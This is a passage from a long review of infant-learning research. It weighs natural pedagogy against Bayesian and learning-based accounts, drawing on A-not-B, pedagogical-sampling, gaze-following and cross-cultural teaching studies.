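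The fourth step is the weakest. I may know that your keys belong on the hook, but if I see you put them in a drawer, I look in the drawer. Csibra's own idea that babies learn something like generic sentences makes the search error harder to explain, because a generic belief allows exceptions. A baby who has learned where such toys belong should still be able to find one that he has just watched someone put elsewhere. He might think the adult is asking where the toy belongs, and A would then be a sensible answer. Otherwise, the lesson can mislead him only if his memory of B is already weak or if reaching for A is hard to resist.

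### Which lesson

The philosopher Marion Vorms raised a problem with the third step. In *Natural pedagogy and A-not-B tasks*, she asks what exactly the babies have generalized. They might have learned something about the toy, about the container, or about what to do in this situation. But the adult hides the toy and the baby looks for it, so he can't simply be copying what she did. Vorms also notes that babies make the same mistake with containers that have nothing under them, and then there is no toy to belong anywhere. (She gives the error rates for the two groups that nobody addressed as 57 and 64 percent, but these look like the shares of babies who didn't make the mistake.)

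In his reply, *György Gergely on the A-not-B task*, Gergely concedes that the experiment doesn't show which lesson the babies learned, but he doesn't think the theory should specify it. On his account, babies start by expecting to learn something general, and the situation and what they already know help them work out how general it is. Other experiments can show which conclusion they reached. He cites one from 1978, in which Shubert and colleagues changed the toy before hiding it under B. Only 4 of 12 babies looked under A on the first search, compared with 11 of 12 when the toy stayed the same. Gergely argues that changing the toy shouldn't have mattered if the babies had learned only where to reach.

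The result suggests that the toy matters, but a new toy is also more interesting than one the baby has already found several times, so he may watch more closely where it goes and remember the place better. Gergely is right that a theory can leave details to be worked out in each case. But if we can't use it to predict what babies will learn from a particular demonstration, most of the evidence for it has to come from comparing babies who were addressed with babies who weren't.

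There is also some tension with the memory experiment by Yoon and colleagues, in which babies seemed to forget an object's location after someone had addressed them. In the hiding game, the same signals are supposed to teach them where a toy belongs. Gergely could say that the lesson is that the container is for keeping toys in, not where the toy is. That would reconcile the two results, but it would also mean that whether a baby treats a place as important depends on what else is there.

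### Weak memory for the new place

Spencer, Dineva and Smith (2009), commenting on the experiment, argued that an existing model of how babies reach could explain the results without assuming that the babies learned a lesson from the adult. In this model, A and B each have a level of activation, and the baby reaches for whichever has the higher level. Earlier reaches to A raise its level. Seeing the adult hide the toy under B raises B's level, but only briefly.

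Spencer and colleagues assumed that babies take in the toy's location less well when an adult is engaging them socially. In their simulation, they set the strength of the signal from each hiding at 4 when the adult addressed the baby, 7 when she sat sideways and 8 when she was behind the curtain. They took most of the other settings from *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching* (2009), by Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues, and changed a few to suit the babies' age and the more distinctive containers. The simulated babies made about as many mistakes as the real ones.

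This shows that weaker memory for location would be enough to explain the mistakes. It doesn't show that the babies' memory was weaker, because Spencer and colleagues chose the three strengths and didn't measure them. As evidence that it was weaker, they cite the experiment by Yoon and colleagues. Natural pedagogy predicted that result, so a supporter could accept the model and say that it describes how being taught affects memory. In later attempts, Silverstein and colleagues failed to replicate the result, which weakens the evidence for both sides. Topál, Tóth and colleagues (2009) respond that the model and natural pedagogy predict different behavior in certain situations. If so, experiments could decide between them.

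### Fewer mistakes, or more guessing

Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, point out that the babies nobody had addressed chose the wrong container about half the time, as they would if they were guessing between the two. They may have been guessing because an adult who sits sideways, or a hand that comes out of a curtain, is strange and distracting. If so, the friendly signals may not cause the mistake. Babies might make it for the reasons given in earlier explanations whenever the game goes normally, and search at random when it doesn't. A better comparison would be an adult who hides the toy while chatting pleasantly with someone else, because she would be behaving normally without addressing the baby.

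Dunn and Bremner tried a smaller change with 48 nine-month-olds. While the toy was under B, the adult looked at B, at A or straight ahead. When she looked straight ahead, 13 of 16 babies were wrong on their first search for the toy under B, compared with 10 of 16 when she looked at B. Looking at B helped more on later tries, and those babies made an average of 1.31 mistakes before finding the toy, compared with 2.75 when she looked straight ahead. Looking at A made little difference, perhaps because most babies were already searching there.

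The babies were clearly paying attention to the adult, which supports Topál and colleagues. But if misunderstanding her were the only cause of the mistake, fewer babies should have made it once she looked at the right place, and most still got their first search wrong. Dunn and Bremner conclude that the mistake has no single cause and think an account like Spencer and colleagues' best explains their results. Her gaze might also have helped just by drawing the babies' attention to B, whether or not they took it as a message.

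After a wrong search, the babies often looked at the adult. After finding the toy, they looked at her only if she had been looking at A. Dunn and Bremner take this to mean that the babies expected the toy to be where they searched. If that is right, the babies weren't just telling her where the toy belongs while knowing that it was under B, so the fourth step of the argument needs other support.

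### Why the mistake would be systematic

If Topál and colleagues are even partly right, the habit that teaches a child to use a fork can also mislead him in the hiding game. A baby who was guessing would find the toy about half the time, but a baby who has learned that it belongs under A will usually miss it when it is hidden elsewhere. His mistakes all go the same way, and the adult unintentionally strengthens the lesson each time she hides the toy under A again. An assistant that took a correction to one sentence as a rule for every letter would go wrong just as consistently.

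A learner could avoid this by noticing that the adult is playing a game, since the general reading is only a default, as Gergely stresses in *György Gergely replies to Marion Vorms and Olivier Morin*. But a ten-month-old may not know what a hiding game is, and the adult speaks to him in the same voice she uses to show him how a cup works. Whether he does better by assuming a lesson depends on how often people who talk to him that way are showing him something general, which none of these experiments measured.

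## What a learner can infer from a teacher's choice of examples

If Topál and colleagues are right about the hiding game, babies make their mistake because they treat a game as a lesson. A more careful baby would compare how likely the adult's actions were if she was teaching him with how likely they were if she was only playing. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) modelled this kind of reasoning mathematically in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. In their model, a teacher picks examples to help the learner, so a learner who knows this can also learn from the examples she chose not to show.

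The account combines the ordinary mathematics of learning from evidence with an assumption about where the evidence came from. It has no special rule that what people show you is true of a whole kind.

### Where examples come from

A learner can use Bayes' theorem to work out how strongly to believe a hypothesis, h, after seeing some data, d. For each hypothesis under consideration, the learner multiplies the prior probability, P(h), which is how plausible the hypothesis seemed beforehand, by the likelihood, P(d|h), which is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The learner then scales the results so that they add up to one.

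The likelihood of an example depends on how it was chosen. Suppose a room contains 20 things, including five animals, two of which are cats. A woman points at a cat and says a foreign word that could mean "cat" or "animal". If she picked something at random from the room and then told you whether the word applied to it, she had a 1 in 20 chance of picking that cat whatever the word means, so you can't tell from her example which meaning is right. Shafto and colleagues call this way of choosing examples weak sampling.

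In strong sampling, the teacher picks examples at random from the things the word applies to. With five animals, two of them cats, her chance of picking a particular cat is 1 in 2 if the word means "cat" and 1 in 5 if it means "animal", so picking it favors "cat" by 2.5 to 1. If she picks three times and gets a cat each time, the evidence favors "cat" by almost 16 to 1. People seem to reason similarly, since they extend a new word to fewer things after three examples than after one.

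A teacher doesn't pick at random in either sense. To teach you the word for "animal", she would avoid pointing at three cats, because she can see what you would conclude. Shafto and colleagues call this kind of choice pedagogical sampling, and describe the teacher's side of it like this:

P_T(d|h) ∝ P_L(h|d)^α

In this equation, h is the lesson the teacher wants to get across and d is an example she could use. P_L(h|d) is how strongly the learner would believe the lesson after seeing that example, and P_T(d|h) is the chance that the teacher chooses it. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we work out the right-hand side for each example and scale the results to add up to one. The exponent α sets how strongly she prefers the most convincing examples. If it is 0, she picks at random from the examples that fit the lesson, and as it grows she comes closer to always picking the most convincing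 one. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1 in all their experiments, so the teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that would make the learner twice as sure.

The learner reasons back from the example to the lesson:

P_L(h|d) ∝ P_T(d|h) P(h)

The learner applies Bayes' theorem, using the probability that the teacher would choose these examples as the likelihood. The equations for the teacher and the learner depend on each other, since the teacher considers what the learner will conclude and the learner considers what the teacher would choose. To solve them, Shafto and colleagues start with a learner who thinks the examples are random, work out what a teacher would show that learner, then work out what a learner who expected those choices would conclude, and repeat until the probabilities stop changing. They don't claim that people do these steps in their heads.

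### One squeak, two conclusions

Suppose a child knows that a toy has either one function or two, and thinks both are equally likely. The child sees someone make it squeak, and nothing else happens.

The person may have come across the toy by accident, with a 0.3 chance of discovering each of its functions. If the toy only squeaks, the chance of what the child saw is 0.3. If it also lights up, the person must have found the squeak and missed the light, which has a chance of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the toy has only one function is now 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.21), or about 0.59. The child has learned that the toy squeaks, but very little about whether it does anything else.

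Now suppose she is a teacher who knows the toy. She will certainly show him the squeak, and if there is a light, she will show him that too nine times out of ten. The chance that he sees only a squeak is 1 if the toy has one function and 0.1 if it has two. After seeing the same squeak, he puts the probability of one function at 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91, so he is fairly sure that the toy does nothing else.

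The figure of nine times out of ten is an assumption, but the equations give similar numbers. A learner who thinks the squeak was an accident gives a second function a probability of 0.41. A teacher who wants him to know about the light can show only the squeak, which leaves him 0.41 sure of the truth, or show both functions, which makes him certain. With α at 1, she shows only the squeak with probability 0.41 / (0.41 + 1), or 0.29. A learner who expects this will be 0.77 sure that a toy has one function if she shows only the squeak. After four such rounds, the teacher leaves out the light about one time in ten and the learner is 0.90 sure. If the rounds went on forever, she would never leave it out, and he would be certain.

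This certainty depends on strong assumptions. The teacher must know how the toy works and have time to show everything it does, and she and the learner must start with the same beliefs about what is possible. The learner must also have already thought of the right answer. For example, a child who has never imagined that a toy could light up cannot rule out that possibility.

### Corners and edges

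Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 undergraduates in a game about rectangles. The teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks two points, which the computer labels as inside or outside it. The learner sees only the labeled points and has to draw the rectangle. He would need six well-placed points to be certain, but if he trusts the teacher, he can make a good guess from two. If both are inside, they are probably at opposite corners.

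The students who played the teacher mostly chose as the model predicts. Adjusted for area, 87 percent of the points they placed inside a rectangle were in its corners, and 97 percent of those they placed outside were close to its edge. Learners who believed a teacher had picked the points drew rectangles with the points at the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves, without seeing the rectangle, did not.

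Students who had already played the teacher followed the model more closely when they became learners. Shafto and colleagues suggest that they remembered which examples they had used, which would have saved them from working out the teacher's reasoning. Four-year-olds have much less experience of teaching, so they may not reason this way.

### Children who stop looking

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, tested this with 85 children aged four to six in a science museum. They built a toy out of colored pipes with four non-obvious functions: one tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played notes, and a third tube hid a mirror.

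An adult told some children, "I'm going to show you how my toy works", and pulled the tube twice to make it squeak. For others she did the same, then broke off and said she had to go and write something down. With a third group, she pretended she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no function at all. She then told every child to see if they could figure out how the toy worked, and left them to play. These are the averages for each group:

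| | Taught | Lesson interrupted | Apparent accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of action tried | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Share of playtime spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | n/a |
| Seconds of play | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |

The taught children tried fewer things and found fewer of the toy's other functions, as the model predicts if they had concluded that the toy only squeaked. They also tried fewer things in the first minute, so the difference wasn't just because they stopped playing sooner.

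The interrupted lesson matters most for natural pedagogy. Children in that group heard the same friendly voice and saw the same demonstration, but they had reason to think the adult might have shown them more. The attention account would not easily explain why they explored more than the taught children, since the adult had directed their attention to the squeaker just as strongly. But Bonawitz and colleagues tested the taught children against the other three groups combined, which doesn't establish that an interrupted lesson differs from a complete one. On two of the measures, the interrupted group falls between the taught children and the rest.

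Children might also explore less because they think the adult wants them to play with the squeaker, or that squeaking is the proper use of the toy. They could believe either and still suspect that the toy does other things. The researchers could have tested this by asking the children how many things the toy did.

### Lessons for somebody else

If children reason about the teacher's choice, they can draw the same inference from a lesson given to someone else, as long as she would have chosen the same demonstration for them. In a second experiment, with 64 children, Bonawitz and colleagues had the adult teach some children directly. Others watched from two meters away as she gave the same lesson to another child or to their parent. The rest overheard her say to herself, "I like to make my toy squeak", as she pulled the tube.

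Children who saw the experimenter teach another child behaved much like those she taught directly, trying an average of 3.94 kinds of action compared with 3.13. Those who saw her teach their parent tried 5.31, and those who saw her amuse herself tried 5.13. Bonawitz and colleagues think children assume that another child knows about as much as they do, so they expect the experimenter to leave out the same things when teaching either of them. She may leave things out for an adult because adults already know them or wouldn't find them interesting.

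The older brother on the sofa can therefore learn from a lesson meant for his sister if he thinks he knows as little about lamps as she does. However, children may just have paid more attention to an unfamiliar child than to their own parent. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule this out, but note that children learned about the squeaker equally well in both cases.

They conclude that ostensive signals directed at the child are neither necessary nor sufficient for him to treat a demonstration as a lesson. The claim that they aren't necessary needs some care, because the adult still gave the other child plenty of ostensive signals. The experiment shows that the signals don't have to be for the observer, but not that he could do without any signals.

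### Accidents, demonstrations and lessons

Being taught can also make children explore more. Butler and Markman (2010), in *Pedagogical Cues Influence Children's Inductive Inference and Exploratory Play*, taught three- and four-year-olds that a small wooden block was called a "blicket". Later, while tidying up, the experimenter either said "Look, watch this!" and placed the block on some paperclips, or said "Oops!" and seemed to drop it on them. Either way, the paperclips stuck to it. The experimenter then put out ten more blickets that looked the same but weren't magnetic, and left the child alone for a minute.

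Four-year-olds who had seen the deliberate demonstration spent an average of 47 seconds trying to pick up paperclips with the new blocks, compared with 25 seconds after the accident. Half of the 16 three-year-olds tried after the demonstration, and none did after the accident. "Oops!" may have made the magnetism seem bad, so in a second experiment the experimenter said "Wow!" in both cases. He also picked up about the same number of paperclips each time. More three-year-olds still tried after the demonstration (12 of 16) than after the accident (five of 16).

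This is consistent with the result with the squeaky toy. Children who think blickets are magnetic have a reason to keep trying when one fails, and children who think a toy only squeaks have a reason to stop exploring it. In both experiments, the children acted as if they had learned more from the demonstration than from the accident. But Butler and Markman's experiment comes closer to testing the genericity assumption than Bonawitz and colleagues' does, because its children had to form an expectation about other objects of the same kind.

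As Butler and Markman acknowledge, the demonstration was both deliberate and meant for the child, so either could explain the result. A dissertation, *Preschoolers' use of communicative cues to guide inductive inference*, separated these explanations in six experiments with 312 children, who saw the same function produced by accident, on purpose, or in a demonstration for their benefit. The children's inferences depended strongly on which of these they saw. But in a 2012 paper by Butler and Markman, three-year-olds drew the same conclusions about other objects from a deliberate action as from a demonstration meant for them, which suggests that children learn to tell the two apart during the preschool years.

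Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, note that young children sometimes take almost any confident action with a new object as the way people in general use it. They suggest that children can draw this conclusion without a lesson, but that a lesson may make them rely on it more. That would fit better with a model in which evidence adds up by degrees than with a theory in which ostensive signals switch children to a different way of reading an action.

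### Teachers who leave things out

A teacher who says nothing false can still mislead a learner who expects to be shown everything important. In *Sins of omission*, Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) asked six- and seven-year-olds to rate a puppet who taught another puppet one function of a toy. The children already knew whether the toy had only that function or three more. They rated the puppet much lower if it had left functions out, although the demonstration was the same in both cases. When the puppet later showed them a new toy, they explored it more widely if the puppet had left functions out before.

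In the toy example, the learner can allow for such doubts by changing the likelihoods. Suppose he thinks that, if the toy also lights up, there is an even chance that the teacher knows only about the squeak. The chance that she shows just the squeak is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. His confidence that the toy has one function falls from 0.91 to 0.65, so he has good reason to keep looking for others.

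Younger children find it harder to judge teachers who leave out information. In *Order Matters* (2018), Gweon and Asaba showed children one teacher who demonstrated a toy's only function and another who demonstrated just one of a toy's four functions. Six- and seven-year-olds gave the teacher who left out functions a lower rating, whichever teacher they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they saw the other teacher first. When asked to choose between the two after seeing both, even four-year-olds preferred the teacher who had left nothing out.

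A four-year-old may not think of what a teacher could have shown until he has seen another teacher do better. Gweon and Asaba compare this to the way children judge language. If a boy has eaten all the cookies, an adult will object to the sentence "the boy ate some of the cookies", but children under six often accept it, perhaps because "all" doesn't come to mind as something the speaker could have said.

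Four-year-olds seem to draw the right conclusion from a lesson before they can easily think of what else the teacher could have done. If they do, this is a puzzle for the Bayesian account, in which the learner compares what the teacher did with those alternatives. The children may be using a simpler rule, such as "she has shown me how it works, so that's how it works", which gives the same answer when the teacher is good. But a child who used only that rule would have no reason to explore more after a lesson was interrupted. He would also need to know some exceptions, which children may well learn one at a time.

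### What eye contact is for

In natural pedagogy, eye contact and a friendly voice lead the infant to expect something general. In the Bayesian account, they are only good evidence that the person is choosing what to show with the infant in mind. Other evidence can support the same inference, and the signals are no longer useful evidence if the infant knows that the person wasn't free to choose or didn't know what there was to show.

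Shafto and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary. They see the genericity assumption as a prior, which makes general lessons more plausible from the start when someone is teaching. Their own model concerns the likelihood, and Bayes' theorem uses both.

The model may even need such a prior to explain the infant experiments. Suppose an adult makes one toy squeak in front of a baby, who wonders whether all toys of that sort squeak or only this one. A teacher would make it squeak to teach him either thing, so the likelihoods are equal and he ends up believing whatever he believed before. He can infer from the teacher's choice that this toy probably does nothing else, but not whether the next one will squeak. The model therefore still needs part of the genericity assumption, although that part could be an ordinary belief, such as that similar things work alike or that people rarely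 bother to teach facts about a single object.

A teacher's choice of examples is more informative when there are several objects to choose from. In a study by Rhodes and others that Shafto and colleagues cite, six-year-olds who had to teach someone a fact about dogs tended to choose a golden retriever, a dalmatian and a collie over three dalmatians. A learner who expects teachers to choose this way can tell from the examples how general the lesson is, without assuming that every lesson is about a whole kind.

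The evidence for the two theories comes from children of different ages. Most of the babies in the natural pedagogy experiments were under 18 months old, while the children in these experiments were at least three. Bonawitz and colleagues accept that babies might begin with ostensive signals and learn by preschool age that lessons can also come without them. Babies may reason about choices too. In a study by Xu and Denison, infants were surprised when a blindfolded person drew unlikely balls from a box, but much less so when the person could see and choose. This shows that babies have some understanding of the difference between choice and chance, but not that they know when someone is choosing for their benefit.

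The theories also differ on what a learner should do when the teacher is ignorant or unhelpful. According to *Didn't know, or didn't show?* (2017), by Bonawitz, Gweon and a colleague, preschoolers judging a teacher consider both what she knew and how much she left out. The Bayesian account explains why they should. Natural pedagogy lets children drop the general reading when they have reason to, but it is much less specific about what counts as a reason or how much difference it should make. Jacob and Gergely's deferential beliefs fit the Bayesian account less well, since a child who accepts something purely on authority has no reason to ask how well the teacher knows the toy.

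### Experiments that could decide

The most useful experiment would give babies the signals from an adult who had not chosen the example. An adult could greet a one-year-old warmly and make eye contact while clearly discovering by accident that a new toy squeaks. If the signals alone lead babies to generalize, the baby should be as confident that similar toys squeak as he would be after a real lesson. On the Bayesian account, he should be less sure, because nobody chose the squeak to teach him anything. The researchers would have to make sure he understood that the squeak was an accident. Otherwise, they could conclude very little if he was equally confident in both cases.

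Another experiment would keep the signals and the demonstration the same but vary what else the adult could have shown. She makes one toy squeak while a second toy of the same sort is either within her reach or out of it. If babies already tend to expect similar toys to work alike, a teacher who wanted to show that only the first one squeaks would try the second to show that it is silent. The baby should therefore be more confident that both squeak when she could have tried the second toy and didn't than when it was out of reach. The genericity assumption alone predicts no difference, since she addresses the baby in the same way each time.

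## Whether the sensitivity is inherited or learned

A baby who expects a lesson when an adult looks at him and says hello may have been born ready to expect one. Or he may have learned to expect one, if the people who greeted him in his first months usually went on to show him something. Most of the infant experiments can't separate these possibilities, because they show only what babies do at a particular age.

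Csibra and Gergely think the readiness is an adaptation for learning from adults. They support this by claiming that such teaching is unique to humans and found in every society. In *Natural pedagogy as evolutionary adaptation* (2011), they also argue that what we know of early human technology fits better with an ability that evolved separately than with a by-product of language.

The argument about language is the most speculative. Mattos and Hinzen (2015), in *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy*, argue that the pointing babies use and understand at around ten months is already part of a developing capacity for language. Csibra and Gergely's theory also requires human culture to have become complex enough to puzzle learners before people could evolve a special way of teaching it, as *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* explains. So the adaptation might explain how people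 preserved difficult skills, but not how those skills first became difficult.

If Csibra and Gergely are right, the sensitivity should appear early, exist in every culture and take a form that other animals lack. They stress that babies respond to ostensive signals well before they show any sign of learning from them, so babies can't have learned to respond because the lessons were useful. Csibra and Gergely say that finding a similar system in another species wouldn't refute them, because two species can evolve the same ability independently.

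### Heyes's alternative

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes agrees that babies are receptive to teaching, but she doubts that evolution made them so for that purpose. Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, examines five abilities that the theory relies on. She asks whether babies reliably have each one, whether they inherit it, and whether natural selection favored it because it helps with teaching. In her view, none of the five passes all three tests. These are her answers to the first two questions:

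| Ability | Do infants reliably have it? | Do they inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to eye contact | Yes | Unclear; they may inherit only a liking for faces |
| Liking for well-timed responses | Yes | Yes |
| Liking for infant-directed speech | Yes | Yes, at least for high, emotional voices |
| Gaze following | Yes, from about four months | Probably not, only a tendency to follow movement |
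| Selective copying of unexplained actions | Unclear | No evidence that they do |

Much of her case for answering no to the third question comes from other animals. Iguanas, mouse lemurs and chickens all react differently to eyes that look at them and eyes that look away, and there is some evidence that week-old rhesus monkeys prefer eye contact. Csibra and Gergely had argued that babies' liking for well-timed responses is more likely to be about learning than bonding, since birds bond with their mothers without such a liking. Later experiments showed that birds like well-timed responses too. Newly hatched quail were more likely to approach a mother's call if they had heard it in response to their own distress calls. The timing even overcame their usual preference for their own species' calls.

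Heyes also doubts that infant-directed speech is a special signal. Emotional adults speak to one another in much the same way, only at a lower pitch. Mothers of four-month-olds raised their pitch further when the babies looked happier in response. People also use similar sounds to control dogs and horses. She concludes that babies may simply like high-pitched voices.

Heyes calls her alternative cultural pedagogy. A baby who likes faces, high voices and responsive people spends a lot of time attending to adults, and becomes sensitive to their cues through ordinary learning. He learns that when someone looks at him and then turns away, there is usually something worth seeing in that direction. He copies an action, an adult smiles, and he copies more. In experiments that Heyes cites, adults praised children for copying certain actions, and the children began to copy other actions they hadn't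 been praised for. Evolution may only have made a smile or a touch more rewarding to us than it was to our ancestors. Adults can make children teachable without intending to, just by looking at what interests them and smiling at what pleases them.

Csibra and Gergely could reply that evolution often puts old traits to new uses, so a preference that babies share with chickens may still have become a way of recognizing teachers. They would then need evidence that selection changed the trait in humans for this purpose, and Heyes found none. The genericity assumption, which isn't among her five abilities, gives them a better reply. A baby could learn from rewards that a greeting comes before something interesting, but that wouldn't explain why he assumes that what adults show him is true of a whole kind of thing. Heyes could answer that he learns this too, if what they show him usually is true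 of other objects of that kind. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it in the way researchers have tested learning accounts of gaze following.

### Learning to follow a gaze by reward

Jochen Triesch and colleagues used a computer model to show how a baby could learn to follow a gaze without understanding anything about what other people see or want. In *New evidence for learning-based accounts of gaze following*, Silverstein, Westermann and colleagues list what such models need. The baby must find some things more interesting than others, lose interest in what he has been looking at, and learn from rewards. The caregiver must tend to look at things the baby finds interesting.

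Suppose a baby gets bored with his mother's face and looks away at random. Sometimes he happens to look where she is looking, and he is more likely to see something interesting there than elsewhere. When he does, the pleasure makes him a little more likely to look the same way the next time her head is turned like that. After many repetitions, he learns to follow her gaze.

This model left out eye contact and other communicative signals. Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura (2020), in *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, added them to a simpler one. Their simulated baby watches an adult turn to one of two objects and either follows her gaze or picks an object at random. Each time, he updates the value he puts on what he did:

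new Q = Q + α × (R × P − Q)

Here Q is the value, R is the reward for looking at the same object as the adult, P is the chance of getting it, and α is how fast he learns. The researchers set R to 1 and α to 0.005. P is 1 if he follows her gaze and 0.5 if he picks at random. Q starts at zero and rises to 0.005 the first time he follows her gaze. After about 140 times, it reaches 0.5. The value of looking at random never gets above 0.5, so he comes to prefer following her gaze.

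Ishikawa and colleagues then made P rise and fall with how communicative the adult was, and made α depend on how attentive the baby was. In the version they find most realistic, a communicative adult also makes the baby more attentive. The simulated baby took about 1,750 trials to settle into a stable habit, and then followed the adult's gaze about 75 percent of the time, whether or not she had communicated with him. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that babies' earlier experience may help explain why some studies find an effect of eye contact and others don't.

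The ages in two studies don't quite fit the idea that eye contact matters less once a baby has had enough practice. Ishikawa and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten-month-olds followed an adult's gaze more often than chance only after she made eye contact, and not after she shivered or did nothing. In the 2018 study by Gredebäck and others, six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze without any signal. We would expect the older babies to need the signal less.

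The experiment with ten-month-olds also measured heart rate, a sign of the babies' state that doesn't depend on where they look. Eye contact raised their heart rate, although they looked at the adult's face for about as long in every version. Babies with higher heart rates were more likely to follow her gaze afterwards, with or without eye contact. So eye contact may work partly by exciting babies, which fits the attention account, but excitement explained only part of its effect in this experiment.

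The model also can't explain why eye contact matters, because Ishikawa and colleagues assumed that it makes looking more rewarding. Csibra and Gergely could say that babies inherit this effect, and Heyes could say that they learn it.

### A prediction from a robot

A learning account is easier to test if it predicts something that its rival doesn't. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (Silverstein, Feng and colleagues, 2021) takes such a prediction from a robot that Nagai and colleagues trained in 2006. The robot's camera pointed at a person's face while she held up an object and looked at it. The robot then turned its head. If this brought the object to the center of its view, its program stayed the same, and if not, the program changed slightly at random. Over time, the robot made fewer wrong movements. It learned to follow a gaze left or right before up or down, because the images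 of the face varied more from side to side.

To see whether babies learn in the same order, Silverstein and colleagues showed them a photograph of a woman looking straight at them, with copies of an object above, below and on either side of her. Then only her eyes moved, towards one of the copies. The researchers timed how long babies looked at the copies and calculated what percentage of that time went to the one she was looking at. A baby who ignored her eyes would score about 25 percent.

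The 40 twelve-month-olds averaged 34 percent when she looked to the side and 18 percent when she looked up or down. The 20 eighteen-month-olds scored almost the same. When an object simply appeared on the screen without a face, babies looked at it about equally well in every direction, so they had no general difficulty looking up or down. Statistical tests found no reliable gaze following in either direction among the 20 six-month-olds. However, the averages printed for them, 33 and 34 percent, are about as high as the older babies' best scores and don't match the test results beside them, so it is unclear how badly they did.

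These results fit the first half of the robot's prediction. The second half is that babies later learn to follow a gaze up and down, and the eighteen-month-olds hadn't yet learned this.

Silverstein and colleagues argue that natural pedagogy gives no reason to expect a difference between directions, and that it predicts gaze following even at six months, since the woman looked at the baby first. But six-month-olds usually see a whole head turn in these experiments, and a small eye movement in a photograph is much easier to miss. A baby could expect the woman to show him something and still not notice where her eyes went. Babies of five to nine months also follow moving objects better from side to side than up and down, so the difference may not come from learning about gaze.

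Silverstein and colleagues argue that babies don't need to understand intentions to follow a gaze, though they accept that babies who learn to follow one may also understand intentions. This argument weakens one reason for believing in an inherited readiness for communication, but it isn't evidence that no such readiness exists.

### Sighted infants of blind parents

Researchers can't ethically deprive babies of eye contact, but some sighted babies get much less of it because their parents are blind. *Early Social Experience Affects the Development of Eye Gaze Processing* (Senju, Vernetti and colleagues, 2015) tested 14 such babies at six to ten months and again at 12 to 16 months. It compared how they and babies of sighted parents looked at faces, and whether they followed a gaze.

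Babies of blind parents paid less attention to adults' eyes and to where adults were looking. According to the paper's summary, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Infants With Blind Parents Pay Less Attention to Eyes*, the difference grew after 12 months. These babies weren't behind in general, and Birkbeck's *Infants of blind parents pay less attention to eyes* reports that their visual attention and memory were advanced at eight months. Growing up with much less eye contact doesn't seem to prevent babies from developing ordinary social skills.

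A difference that starts small and grows suggests that babies begin with some interest in eyes, which experience then strengthens or lets fade. If they learned everything about eye contact from their parents, we might expect a large difference early on. Both theories allow for an initial interest that changes, since Csibra too thinks babies refine the signals through experience.

Brain recordings suggest that experience affects babies' sensitivity to eye gaze within the first year. *Infant neural sensitivity to eye gaze depends on early experience* reports the brain responses of babies aged six to ten months as they watched a face shift its gaze towards or away from them. Babies with sighted parents responded differently to the two shifts, while babies with blind parents did not. Csibra and Gergely had cited brain responses at four months as evidence that babies treat eye contact as an ostensive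 signal. If those responses depend on months of eye contact with a parent, they are weaker evidence that the sensitivity is inherited.

But this evidence doesn't show whether a baby with a blind parent learns less from being shown something. He may simply have learned that his mother's voice is a better sign that she is addressing him. Researchers could test this by greeting such babies by voice before a demonstration and seeing how far they generalize what they are shown.

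### Teaching among the Aka

Some anthropologists think adults in most societies rarely teach children. David Lancy concluded in 2010 that teaching is rare in accounts by anthropologists and historians, even if teaching includes simply showing someone something on purpose. Barbara Rogoff describes a Mayan community where children learn by watching adults, listening in and joining their work. If children can learn a whole culture this way, there was less selection pressure for an inherited readiness to be taught.

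In *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, Hewlett and Roulette (2016) looked for teaching among the Aka, hunter–gatherers in the forests of central Africa. They filmed ten babies aged 12 to 14 months for an hour each, mostly in camp. They counted an interaction as natural pedagogy if an adult or child drew the baby's attention with a signal, such as pointing, eye contact or the baby's name, and conveyed a skill or piece of knowledge. They sent videos to Gergely to check that they were using the term as he did.

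Researchers saw 169 acts of teaching, 41 of which were cases of natural pedagogy. Eight of the ten babies received it. Parents and others showed babies how to cut with a knife, dig for roots, build a fire and hold a younger baby. Nearly half of the teaching episodes lasted less than three seconds. In one, a baby was chopping food with a knife, and a parent silently adjusted the baby's arm and went back to watching.

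Anthropologists who were watching for something else may have missed these episodes because they are so brief. Hewlett had seen Aka parents teach babies to use axes decades earlier, but he was still surprised at how often it happened. Csibra and Gergely make a similar point about Lancy's own book on the Kpelle people of Liberia. Lancy concluded that parents there don't teach directly, but he also described them demonstrating skills and correcting children's attempts.

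The Aka study also gives Lancy and Rogoff some support. In an average hour, the babies received under four minutes of teaching but spent about nine minutes practicing skills and 18 minutes on someone's lap facing the rest of the camp, where they could watch everyone. And the adults were resting in camp, so they had more time for babies than they would at work. Hewlett and Roulette think that watching, joining in and practicing matter at least as much as teaching.

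Adults on Tanna, in Vanuatu, raise the pitch of their voices when they talk to babies. In the videos of the Aka, no adult used infant-directed speech, and adults explained something in words only six times in ten hours. Babies everywhere may inherit a response to infant-directed speech, but if they do, the Aka teach without relying on it.

Even if adults taught babies in every society, that would not show that babies inherit a readiness to be taught. People cook in every society, and children learn to cook. If researchers found a society with no teaching, Csibra and Gergely could say that its babies have the readiness but nobody uses it. It would be more informative to test whether babies who receive more teaching respond more strongly to the signals. In the Aka videos, babies who received more natural pedagogy also imitated more. That fits Heyes's account, but it could also be because parents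 taught more to babies who were keen to copy them, and the study had only ten babies.

### Dogs, wolves and chimpanzees

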